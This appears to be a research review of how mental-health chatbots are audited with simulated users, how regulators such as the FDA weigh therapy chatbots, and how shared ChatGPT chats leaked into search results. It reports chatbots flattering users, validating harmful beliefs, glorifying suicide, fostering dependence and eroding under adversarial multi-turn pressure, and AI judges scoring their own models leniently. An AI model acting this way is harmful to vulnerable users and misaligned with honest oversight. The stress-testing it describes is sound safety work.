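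| Aggression escalation | 11,612 | Normalising aggression (6,437); promoting aggression and revenge (5,175) |
| Eating disorder enablement | 6,535 | Promoting harmful control of diet (4,583); promoting disordered eating (1,952) |

The sizes of these groups can't be used to rank the dangers of real chatbots, because the researchers wrote equal numbers of scenarios for each condition. The groups also partly reflect the subject of the conversation. In the aggression group, 87 per cent of the replies came from homicide scenarios, and in the eating disorders group, 94 per cent came from anorexia scenarios. The software compared each reply together with the user's message, so it would tend to group replies by topic even if the models had made the same mistake in all of them.

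The failure modes are still useful to a developer because many of the bad replies sound kind. In one suicide scenario, a user describes putting their affairs in order for a relative, and Gemma praises them for being practical and responsible. A filter for dangerous words would probably flag neither message.

### What the stages show

GPT-5's replies were worst at the first stage and improved as the crisis became more obvious. They made matters worse 20.8 per cent of the time at the first stage and 6.9 per cent at the fourth. Gemma and Llama also improved over the first four stages, while Euryale stayed about equally bad. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues conclude that models respond better to explicit symptoms than to indirect signs of distress.

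This is plausible, but the judge had an unfair advantage because it knew how each story was supposed to end. In Mia's case, the model saw only a message from a child who was pleased that a chatbot had remembered her puppy's name. A cheerful answer is bad only if Mia is becoming dependent on the chatbot, and most children who write something similar are not. The study included no conversations with users who stayed well, so a model that treated every friendly message as an emergency might have scored better than it deserved.

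The researchers also emphasise that 54.8 per cent of the harmful replies came from the first two stages. But those stages make up half of the study's stages (12 of 24), so an even spread would have produced about 50 per cent.

Only homicide has a fifth stage, and it was among the hardest conditions throughout, so the severe decline they report at that stage in three of the models may partly reflect the condition. Gemma improved matters in 51.1 per cent of its fifth-stage replies, compared with 67.8 per cent at the fourth stage across several conditions and 37.8 per cent for homicide as a whole. Llama's fifth-stage result was close to its homicide average. Only Euryale seems to have become clearly worse, with 86.5 per cent harmful replies at the fifth stage against 77.4 per cent for homicide overall.

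### An audit that doctors checked

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), first published in February, included a clinician check of chatbot replies, which the MIT study lacked. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or approval for a risky plan. Each of the 30 simulated users talked to nine chatbots three times, which made 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

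Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and, unlike MIT's prewritten messages, could react to what the chatbot said. It had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure, so the results show how the chatbot behaved under pressure. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each whole conversation from 1 to 10 for how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, and Sonnet scored each exchange in the same way.

Models gave concerning replies most often to simulated users with psychosis or mania, and least often to those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Users who glorified extreme states, sought emotional dependence or wanted help with risky actions got worse replies than users who only wanted reassurance. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except Grok. Simulated users without a mental health problem received significantly less concerning replies, which suggests that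 the test detected something specific to vulnerable users.

To check the judge, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges, with some overlap. A doctor's ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's and 0.41 with another doctor's. The researchers say the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician. That is fair, but it is a low standard because the doctors agreed so little with each other. Even a judge that perfectly reproduced the doctors' shared view would correlate with any one of them at only about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41), so 0.49 is respectable. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team agreed more closely with the judge on whole conversations (0.73), but had also helped to write the simulated users.

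The audit also found that when four models scored replies, they were more lenient towards their own, which matters to any developer that uses its own model as a judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score in the main audit, an almost perfect 1.02, but this worsened to 1.9 when GPT-5 played the users and judged the replies. Claude's lead was probably real, because 1.9 is still better than the next model's 3.02 in the main audit, but a company that had tested only with its own models would have thought that almost nothing needed fixing.

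One of the lead researchers works for Microsoft AI, which makes the Copilot chatbot and paid for the doctors' ratings. Copilot was not among the nine chatbots. The team is making the simulation software and the data public, so others can check the results.

### Companion apps compared with general models

Both studies tested the models through developers' interfaces, without the instructions, filters and memory that a finished product adds. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the public versions of Replika, three characters on Character.AI and four general chatbots. The team, from a Singapore government agency and the research organisation FAR.AI, published the comparison in October.

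The researchers created six fictional users, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, and wrote two versions of each, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a suicide plan. They ran ten conversations of 20 exchanges for each combination, 960 in all. GPT-5.4 checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours and flagged any it found. The companion apps averaged 15.1 flags per conversation, and the general chatbots averaged 5.0.

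| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok isn't marketed as a companion, but it did about as much harm as Replika, a companion app, even though it fully recognised the crisis in 85 per cent of conversations. A test that checked only whether a chatbot recognised the danger would have rated Grok highly.

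The next table ranks the nine failures by how often they occurred in the companion apps when the user had a plan. The figures are average marks per conversation, calculated from the results for each product.

| Failure | Companion apps, thoughts | Companion apps, plan | General chatbots, thoughts | General chatbots, plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the place of professional care | 2.0 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
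| Minimising or deflecting | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Validating harmful beliefs | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Displacing human connection | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Glorifying or normalising suicide | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Moving the user towards harmful action | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Giving harmful instructions | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Denying the risk | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Shaming the user | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

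The companion apps almost never gave harmful instructions or moved the user towards harmful action until the user had a suicide plan, and they glorified or normalised suicide about five times as often once the user had one. A developer that tested only how the apps replied to suicidal thoughts would have missed most of this behaviour. The apps also pointed users to crisis help in only 17.9 per cent of conversations with a plan, compared with 96.7 per cent for the general chatbots.

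At the first stage, general chatbots did no better than companion apps on displacing human connection, where the chatbot presents itself as better than other people or as the only one who understands. GPT-5.5, one of the safest products overall, averaged 2.5 marks for this per conversation. This is the failure most relevant to the lonely teenager with the homework assistant.

The decimal scores make the ranking look more certain than it is. Six experts reviewed the definitions, but nobody compared the judge's scores with clinicians' readings of the conversations. Only four of the six accepted the definition of "taking the place of professional care", the failure at the top of the table, and the researchers later revised the definitions. Using another judge is unlikely to eliminate the large gap between Claude and Character.AI, but it could easily change the order of the middle rows.

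### What a single question misses

If each of a chatbot's replies has a 99 per cent chance of being safe, regardless of what came before, a one-question test will usually find nothing wrong. Over 51 replies, however, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99^51). Longer tests are therefore useful even if a chatbot's replies don't become less safe as a conversation goes on.

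Models can also become less safe as a conversation goes on. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models with a simulated user who kept pursuing the same harmful request, either for specialised medical advice or about weapons. Depending on the model and the request, the share of safe replies fell from between 85 and 100 per cent on the first reply to between 38 and 61 per cent by the sixth and between 15 and 44 per cent by the fifty-first. Llama 3.2's first replies to both requests were all safe, so a test of single replies would have missed its later unsafe ones.

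The conversation history and the user's tactics changed along with the length, so Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone caused the decline. Their simulated user was a determined attacker, whereas someone in distress may never ask for anything forbidden. Neither request was about a psychological crisis.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that concerning behaviour rose as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. In several hundred conversations, they also replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The next five replies were about 0.4 points less concerning on a ten-point scale. The effect is small, but it is good evidence that one bad reply makes later ones worse.

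The MIT models mostly improved as their conversations went on, which seems to contradict this. This is probably because MIT's users stated their distress more and more plainly, while the users in the other two studies kept pushing the chatbot to fail. A developer should therefore test several ways a conversation can develop. It should also have a judge read whole conversations, because MIT's judge could not tell the first affectionate reply to Mia from the fortieth. Even the longest of these tests, at 51 replies, is far shorter than the four months in which the teenager stopped answering a friend.

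### How closely simulated users resemble patients

The doctors in Weilnhammer's study gave the simulated users' messages an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and called only 1 per cent clearly artificial. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), nine people familiar with treating substance use also rated simulated patients above the midpoint. But *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes another test with simulated users, warns that nobody has a clear standard for such ratings. Clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people usually write to chatbots more directly. AI judges may not solve this problem either, since *PSI-Bench* (2026) cites a case in which their ratings of simulated patients moved in the opposite direction from experts'.

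Each message can also seem realistic when the simulated users as a group do not. In *The Average Patient* (2026), 17 models played patients and answered mental health questionnaires. Answers from real people with the same total scores varied 1.5 to 11 times as much. On a standard depression questionnaire, at moderately severe and severe scores, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms at least 99 per cent of the time, compared with about half of the real people. Even healthy students told to fake the after-effects of an injury answered more like genuine patients than the models did.

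This matters for safety testing because a chatbot may easily recognise someone with every textbook symptom but miss someone who sleeps well and jokes but feels worthless. When the researchers gave the model a real person's pattern of symptoms to put into words, the interviews regained half to two-thirds of the missing variation. Developers could adopt this method fairly cheaply, provided they can get such symptom data without creating a new privacy problem.

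Another weakness of the MIT study is that the simulated users' messages were fixed in advance. Even if a model persuaded Mia to tell her mother about the chatbot, her next message would still show her becoming more dependent. The study can therefore show which replies a judge dislikes, but not whether good replies would have prevented the crisis.

### When the judge is wrong

GPT-5-mini, the judge, did not always label replies consistently. Llama often told users in crisis only that it couldn't help. The judge labeled several hundred of these replies harmful, but labeled the same reply neutral in a scenario where the user had just described a violent confrontation. A judge limited to three labels will have trouble classifying borderline replies like this.

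Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, but argue that the other models' consistently poor results suggest genuine failures. This argument is weak, because a biased judge would also produce consistently poor results. Weilnhammer's audit, in which GPT-5 came second under a judge from Anthropic, is better evidence. The MIT researchers also want clinicians to check the labels in future, which would be more convincing than either argument.

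### New harms and real injuries

The 18 cases come mostly from news reports and lawsuits, so they share incident databases' bias towards sudden events. They are also less varied than 18 cases might seem, because two men each appear under two conditions and one anorexia case consists of researchers posing as vulnerable young people. The MIT researchers acknowledge the reporting bias and respond by varying the users and circumstances. This can show that a known failure affects a new group, but every variation keeps the original chatbot's behaviour, so the method is unlikely to reveal a new kind of failure.

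Developers could base test scenarios on users' own accounts. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums about AI's dangers and chatbot addiction. Many posts described trying to stop using a chatbot, relapsing and finding ways to cope. Such posts could suggest scenarios that few newspapers would report, such as a user who returns after a month away and asks the chatbot whether it missed them. The posts can help developers identify harms, but they can't be used to estimate how common those harms are because the forums attract people who already see a problem.

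A judge classed 51,693 replies as harmful by predicting their effects on invented people. Weilnhammer and colleagues say that their scores describe chatbots and do not predict what will happen to an individual. They defend simulation because running such tests on real patients would be unethical. That is a good reason to use the method, but it leaves harm to real people unmeasured.

To estimate injuries, a developer needs to know how many crisis conversations take place, how often the chatbot replies badly and how often a bad reply leads to harm. Simulation helps to estimate only the second. If 100,000 people have such a conversation and 10 per cent get a bad reply, 100 people are injured if one bad reply in 100 does lasting damage, but only 1 if it is one in 10,000. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. A developer choosing between two versions of a model does not need that figure,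 because the version that replies badly half as often should injure about half as many people, provided the users and the severity of the failures are the same.

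## A therapy chatbot assessed as a medical device

Simulated conversations can show how a chatbot replies to an invented patient, but not whether it helps or harms a real one. Makers of riskier medical devices usually have to provide evidence of how the devices affect patients before selling them. On 6 November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to assess a chatbot that works as a therapist. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

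### One chatbot, five versions

The FDA's staff invented a patient whose doctor has diagnosed major depression. The patient is sometimes tearful because of stress and has repeatedly refused therapy, but is willing to try an app. The doctor prescribes a chatbot built on a large language model for the patient to use alone at home. The chatbot is meant for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. The staff asked the committee about its benefits, risks and safeguards, then changed the product and asked again.

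| Version | Who diagnoses the user | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription, adults | A clinician | Trials with a good comparison group, measures of daily functioning, and rates of missed safety events |
| No prescription, adults with a diagnosis | A clinician, beforehand | Mild cases only, a check on the diagnosis, and evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| No prescription, depression | The chatbot | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials, and a way to stop or get help |
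| No prescription, several conditions involving sadness | The chatbot | A very high standard of evidence and long-term research |
| Prescription, aged 21 and under | A clinician | Large trials with child specialists, designs for each age group, and continuous clinical oversight |

The committee considered the first four versions progressively riskier, although the underlying model could be identical. In the first version, a doctor has already checked whether something else, such as drug use or a metabolic disorder, explains the symptoms. In the third, the chatbot has to check this from what the user types. Committee members thought current AI could not reliably do this, judge how severe a depression was, or detect suicidal intent.

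The committee found the question about children the hardest. Law360 reports that the 11 members sat in silence until the chair, Ami Bhatt, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say." They eventually supported only prescribed use with strict limits.

These are expert opinions about an imaginary product, so they don't show how dangerous any version would be. But a developer could easily copy the exercise, changing one condition at a time to see which safeguards depend on a person who is missing from the next version.

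### What device rules add

A device maker has to state an intended use. A tester can work out whom to recruit and what to measure from "treats major depression in adults who are not in therapy", but not from "supports your wellbeing".

The maker of a new therapy device would probably also have to run a clinical trial. People in mental health trials often improve even on a placebo, so the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) describes comparisons with a sham product that matches the real one in everything except the treatment. The committee wanted a better comparison than a waiting list, which can make the treatment look more effective than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that depression scores fall by 6 points with the chatbot, 5 with a sham chatbot and 2 among people on a waiting list. The chatbot seems to lower scores by 4 points more than the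 waiting list, but 3 of those points come from having something to talk to and expecting it to help.

Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College told the committee about a randomised trial of Therabot, his team's chatbot. Early versions, trained on support forums and therapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective replies, so experts wrote new training material by hand. Users of the resulting version showed strong improvements in depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Staff monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary, so the results are more encouraging for a supervised chatbot than for one that a patient uses alone.

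Trials are also usually too small to detect rare harm. If a chatbot seriously injures one user in 1,000, a trial of 300 people has only a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.999^300). Device makers therefore have to report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA after release, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. The committee also wanted labels to state that the user is talking to AI, what the product is for, and what to do in a crisis.

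The FDA also controls changes to a device. The maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future updates and how it will test them, for the FDA to review in advance. If such rules had applied to ChatGPT, OpenAI would have needed a plan covering its April 2025 personality update or, quite possibly, a new application. A plan can't cover every change. Diana Zuckerman, who runs the National Center for Health Research, an American nonprofit, told the committee that evaluating constantly changing systems was nearly impossible, especially for an agency short of staff.

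### ISO 14971 and a missed sign of suicidal intent

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets out a process similar to the one in the ISO/IEC guide but more detailed. An FDA speaker at the meeting recommended applying the standard's principles throughout the life of a therapy chatbot and named a missed crisis as one hazard.

The manufacturer begins with a plan that includes criteria for acceptable risk. Setting the criteria before seeing results makes it harder to change them later. OpenAI's five steps for sensitive conversations included no such criteria.

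Next, the manufacturer identifies hazards and works out how each could lead to harm. The hazard here is that the chatbot fails to recognise suicidal intent. A patient writes that she has found a new home for her dog and feels calm for the first time in months, and the chatbot congratulates her. She is now in what the standard calls a hazardous situation, because nobody who could help knows she is in danger, and the harm that could follow is a suicide attempt.

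The manufacturer can split the probability of harm into two parts:

P = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose 10,000 patients use the chatbot for a year, 200 of them show suicidal intent, and the chatbot misses 20 of the 200. P₁ is then 0.2 per cent. If one in 20 missed cases leads to an attempt that a prompt response would have prevented, P₂ is 5 per cent and the probability of harm, P = P₁ × P₂, is 0.01 per cent, or one patient a year. Simulated crises can help to estimate how many signs the chatbot misses, but estimating P₂ requires evidence about real patients. A manufacturer without that evidence can judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone, and would therefore treat this risk as very serious.

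The manufacturer then compares the risk with its criteria and reduces it if necessary, starting with the design. The chatbot could ask directly about suicidal thoughts at fixed intervals, so that it relies less on interpreting hints. As a protective measure, a second program could check the messages and alert a clinician. The label could warn patients not to rely on the chatbot in an emergency, but Zuckerman doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings, and the FDA's imaginary patient avoids therapy.

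The standard also requires the manufacturer to verify that each measure works and check whether it creates new risks. Suppose the second program catches half of the 20 missed cases but wrongly flags 3 per cent of the 9,800 patients who are not suicidal. It would find 10 more people in danger and raise 294 false alarms. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that people often ignore frequent alerts, so the new program could cause a clinician to overlook a real emergency. Catching half may also be optimistic, because if both programs use the same model, they will probably miss many of the same hints.

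If the remaining risk is too high and can't practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit. After release, the manufacturer has to collect information about the product in use, and it should revisit the risk analysis if it receives a report that the chatbot missed a crisis.

### Why most chatbots avoid this review

ISO 14971 covers foreseeable misuse, but device rules apply to a developer only if its product is a device. US law defines devices largely by their intended use, such as diagnosing or treating a disease, and excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" for anxiety.

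Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues point out in *Technological folie à deux* (2025) that general chatbots escape device rules because companies do not market them as medical products. People use them for support anyway. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, a November 2026 briefing from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. OpenAI's estimates suggest that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Yet Bhatt opened the FDA meeting by saying that it would not focus on general tools.

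A company can therefore reduce its obligations by making more modest claims about its product. Slingshot AI sells its app Ash as a wellness product for stress and relationship problems. Thomas Hull, a psychologist speaking for the company, told the committee that such products could remain low-risk under existing guidance and that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them. These disclosures are honest and useful, but someone who downloads an app for stress can still become suicidal while using it.

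The FDA could regulate some products as medical devices even if their makers deny a medical purpose, because it can infer intended use from a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution as well as from the company's claims. A chatbot that presents itself as a licensed therapist seems a good candidate. The argument is much harder to make for a general assistant that people happen to confide in.

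### How one safeguard can change a product's class

In European law, whether software is a medical device also depends on its intended purpose. In *Reaching the last mile?*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) examine a chatbot that sends questionnaires to people recovering from a stroke. If the chatbot only collects answers for research on groups of patients, it is not a medical device. But one common questionnaire asks how often people have thought they would be better off dead, and the developer still has to decide what happens when somebody answers "nearly every day".

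- The chatbot can show a standard message with a helpline number, which generally does not make it a device.
- It can automatically alert a clinician, which probably puts it in Class IIb, the second-highest of four classes. An independent body then has to audit the manufacturer.
- It can counsel the person through the crisis, which may put it in Class III, the highest class.

The developer could also leave the question out, but Marsfeldt and colleagues think this might be negligent when the users are stroke survivors, who have a raised risk of suicide. The alert also matters under the AI Act, which treats AI devices in Class IIa or above as high-risk.

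The design researchers reached this legal interpretation with four legal scholars over three rounds of review, but a regulator might disagree. If it is right, a developer that wants to avoid an audit has a reason to show only a phone number. There is a good argument for reviewing alerts, because a clinician who expects one may check on the patient less often, and a failed alert could then be worse than having no alerts. But regulators could offer a shorter review when a developer adds a safeguard to an otherwise low-risk product.

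Some patients may also hide suicidal thoughts if they know that the chatbot will alert a clinician. Asking for consent first would partly solve this, but some people in danger would refuse.

### Reporting harm as doctors report side effects

Dohnány and colleagues propose a central system through which users, teachers and therapists could report harm from chatbots. They base it on Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets people report suspected side effects of a medicine without having to prove that the medicine caused them.

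The Yellow Card scheme already accepts some reports about software. In January 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs the scheme, told the public that they could use it to report harm or distress from regulated mental health technology, and it has edited the Yellow Card website to make this clearer. But coverage is weakest for the products people use most, because many wellbeing apps, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not regulated devices.

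Like incident databases, such reports can't show how common a harm is, but drug regulators partly make up for this by comparing the share of reports that mention it across products. If 30 of 200 reports about one companion app mention self-harm (15 per cent), compared with 50 of 1,000 reports about all the others (5 per cent), somebody should investigate. But a newspaper story about the app could produce the same pattern by prompting its users to report.

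Chatbots would also need different reporting forms. Tablets can be identified by batch number, but a chatbot can change overnight, so a report should record the date, the version and preferably the conversation, which may be very private. Harm that develops slowly would probably remain underreported. *Digital mental health technology user and public perspectives*, by Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad for the MHRA, examined whether people recognise harm from mental health software and how to encourage them to report it, including by building the reporting form into apps. A reporting button inside the chat seems most promising, provided the reports go to a regulator as well as the company.

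### State laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, takes a different approach from device law. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs through a continuing, humanlike relationship, whether or not the company makes any medical claim. As enacted, it requires operators to:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human
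- maintain and publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break
- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they made

People injured by a violation can sue. The law's main advantage is that a company can't avoid it by calling its product entertainment, but it requires no clinical trial and sets no maximum rate of bad replies. The annual count of referrals could also mislead, because an operator whose software misses most crises will make few referrals and may appear to have few users in trouble. Tom Maddox, a member of the FDA's committee, argued that reminders cannot by themselves overcome people's tendency to trust machines too much, and that regulators may have to restrict what chatbots do.

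Other states have different rules. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose what they are and protect users' privacy, according to Mathematica's *Balancing innovation and evidence in the use of AI chatbots*. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general brought the first state enforcement action against a major companion chatbot provider, alleging among other things that its chatbots gave minors mental health advice without professional qualifications, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care*. State legislatures considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026). In *Governing AI for Mental Health*, Aldhalimi argues for a federal framework to replace these varying state rules.

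A strict state law on AI therapy can fail to stop people from using chatbots for it. According to Fortune (2025), the company behind Ash blocked users in Illinois after the state restricted AI therapy, and told them that the law had banned apps like Ash but left general chatbots free to operate. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is a fair one, because someone who loses access to Ash can still open ChatGPT.

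### Would review slow access to help?

Many people who need a therapist can't get one, and several speakers at the FDA meeting worried that device rules would make this worse. Small companies complained about long reviews and high costs. Jacobson warned against approving chatbots only for single diagnoses or only on prescription, because patients often have several conditions and many already use unregulated models.

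Delaying a chatbot's release harms patients only if it works better than what they use now. Suppose 100,000 people would use a new chatbot, and 5 in every 100 of them would recover who otherwise would not. A year's delay would then leave 5,000 people ill for longer. If the chatbot is worse than what they use now, the delay protects them. A company can't tell how its chatbot compares without a good trial.

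The evidence on digital mental health tools is mixed. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which reviews such products, told the committee that self-guided tools help untreated people with mild to moderate depression or anxiety. Committee member John Torous noted that many of the studies used waiting lists or inactive controls. Trainum said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. On a RAND podcast, a speaker suggested that people would probably stop asking chatbots for mental health advice if it weren't useful. Continued use is weak evidence of benefit, because users also returned more often to the version of GPT-4o that flattered them.

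The access argument is most convincing as a case against regulating only products marketed as therapy. Strict review of those alone would push patients towards chatbots that nobody has tested as treatment. Regulators could avoid this by keeping the clinical trial requirement for products marketed as treatment for an illness, while requiring developers of every chatbot that many people use for support to have crisis protocols and report injuries.

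### What the FDA has done since

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. It contains 26 questions but no new rules (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The FDA suggests judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong answer. On that scale, a chatbot that explains what depression is would rank low, and one that decides alone whether a patient is suicidal would rank near the top. Companies that develop the underlying models could voluntarily send the FDA a file about them, but each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

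The FDA's discussion paper does not settle which software counts as a device, according to the law firm Covington's analysis, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Formal guidance could be months or years away. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments, and as of November 2026 the agency had still not authorised any chatbot for mental health care.

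The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if companies monitored their products closely afterwards. It was already running a pilot that lets generative AI devices reach patients before authorisation, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026). Relying on later monitoring could work well for a chatbot that helps people practise breathing exercises, because the company can notice and correct a problem before anyone is badly hurt. It is much riskier for one that treats severe depression, because a patient may die before anyone learns that the chatbot missed a warning sign.

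## Shared ChatGPT conversations and the assessment of privacy harm

Monitoring a chatbot for harm creates privacy risks, but private conversations can also become public without monitoring. In summer 2025, thousands of personal ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results without anyone breaking into OpenAI's systems. The users had made them public by ticking a box, and many probably didn't realise it.

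### A box marked "discoverable"

ChatGPT users can press "Share" to copy a conversation to a web page, then send the address to a friend. Strangers are unlikely to guess the address, but anyone who has it can read the page. On 26 April 2025, OpenAI still told users on its help page that search engines did not index these pages. Two days later, it told them they could choose to allow indexing, according to archived copies of the help page quoted in Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*.

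ChatGPT showed an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable" along with the new address. The explanation underneath, "Allows it to be shown in web searches", was in smaller, lighter text, according to an Ars Technica article reposted in *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (Holburn, 2025).

Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, thinks users' confusion about the dialog was warranted, though some commentators could not see how anyone had misread it. To make an informed choice, a user had to know that an unguessable address can still be public, and that "web searches" meant Google and its competitors, not a search inside ChatGPT. Many people also click through any question that interrupts what they are trying to do. Few people would want Google to list a chat with a friend's name in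 it, so a user could reasonably assume the checkbox meant something else.

On 30 July, Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?* reported that nearly 4,500 of these conversations could be found through Google. Some were about addiction, physical abuse or mental illness. One person wrote about their sex life, their family and what they said was post-traumatic stress disorder. ChatGPT did not show users' names, but some people had included enough detail to identify themselves.

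OpenAI first defended the label as "sufficiently clear". On 31 July its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company had removed the option because it gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident. He called it a "short-lived experiment" and said OpenAI was working to get the pages out of search results.

The 4,500 conversations were only those found by a single Google search. A researcher collected nearly 100,000, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. Another investigation, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025), found 110,000 in the Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages. The Wayback Machine's director said OpenAI had not asked for their removal. Some users whose conversations were archived may never have ticked the box, since the archive could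 save any shared page it came across.

The content of the shared conversations is good evidence that some users did not know what they had agreed to. OpenAI's stated purpose was to help people find useful conversations, and hardly anyone would publish an account of their own trauma for that reason. These figures don't measure how many people misunderstood the box, however. Many of the conversations were harmless requests for LinkedIn posts, and some users surely wanted an audience.

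### Meta's feed and Claude's links

Meta's AI app had a similar problem in June 2025, when users posted conversations, audio clips and images to a public feed, seemingly by accident. By August the app had a "Post to feed" button, with text explaining that anyone could see the post. Willison thought this wording was very clear but could not tell whether Meta had recently changed it, so the case doesn't prove that clear wording fails to prevent accidental posts. Still, it suggests that letting users publish a private chat with one tap is risky, however clearly the button is labelled.

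Shared Grok conversations appeared in Google results that August, including one that explained how to make a Class A drug (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026, Reddit users found a Google search that listed shared Claude conversations. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*).

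In Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026), Anthropic replied that it gives search engines no list of shared chats and that they can find a chat only after someone posts its link publicly, such as on a forum. This is a better design than a checkbox that lets Google index the chat. But a person who sends a link to a friend can't control where the friend posts it, and incidents at three other companies had already shown the risk.

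### A short assessment of the feature

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. In the DPIA, the organisation describes the processing and its purpose, judges whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people and sets out safeguards. Letting search engines list large numbers of personal conversations would very probably require a DPIA. An outsider can reconstruct a short one for ChatGPT's "discoverable" checkbox.

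The description starts with the data and must also cover everyone who receives it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports explicit personal health information in 21.31 per cent of about 180,000 ChatGPT conversations. Much of this information was mild, such as an age or an exercise routine, but 3.62 per cent of the conversations contained highly sensitive details such as clinical histories or stigmatised conditions. Without the tick, the recipients are a friend and anyone to whom the friend forwards the link, while ticking the box adds search engines, their users and anyone who copies the page.

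The next step is to assess necessity. Helping strangers find a good explanation of fractions is a reasonable purpose, but it is separate from sending a chat to a friend, who can open a link without finding it through Google. OpenAI could have served the first purpose with a gallery of conversations that users deliberately submitted. This step would have revealed the harm before anyone estimated its probability, because the assessor would have had to explain why a button for sharing a chat with one person came with an option to let anyone find it through a search engine.

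The risk step would then have shown how serious the mistake could be. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million people share a conversation, 2 per cent of them tick the box, and a quarter of those misunderstand it, so that 5,000 people publish a conversation by accident. If those conversations resembled the sample above, about 180 would expose something like a clinical history. OpenAI could have estimated the real proportion of people who misunderstand the box by showing it to 100 people and asking who would be able to read their chat.

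The possible harms range from embarrassment to blackmail, dismissal or arrest. In one archived conversation, a user in an Arabic-speaking country asked for a story attacking the president. Leaving out the user's name gives only limited protection, since *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that language models can link pseudonymous accounts to real people at scale. The people a user mentions are even worse off. For example, a teenager's classmate whose secrets are in the chat never saw the box and may never learn that the page exists.

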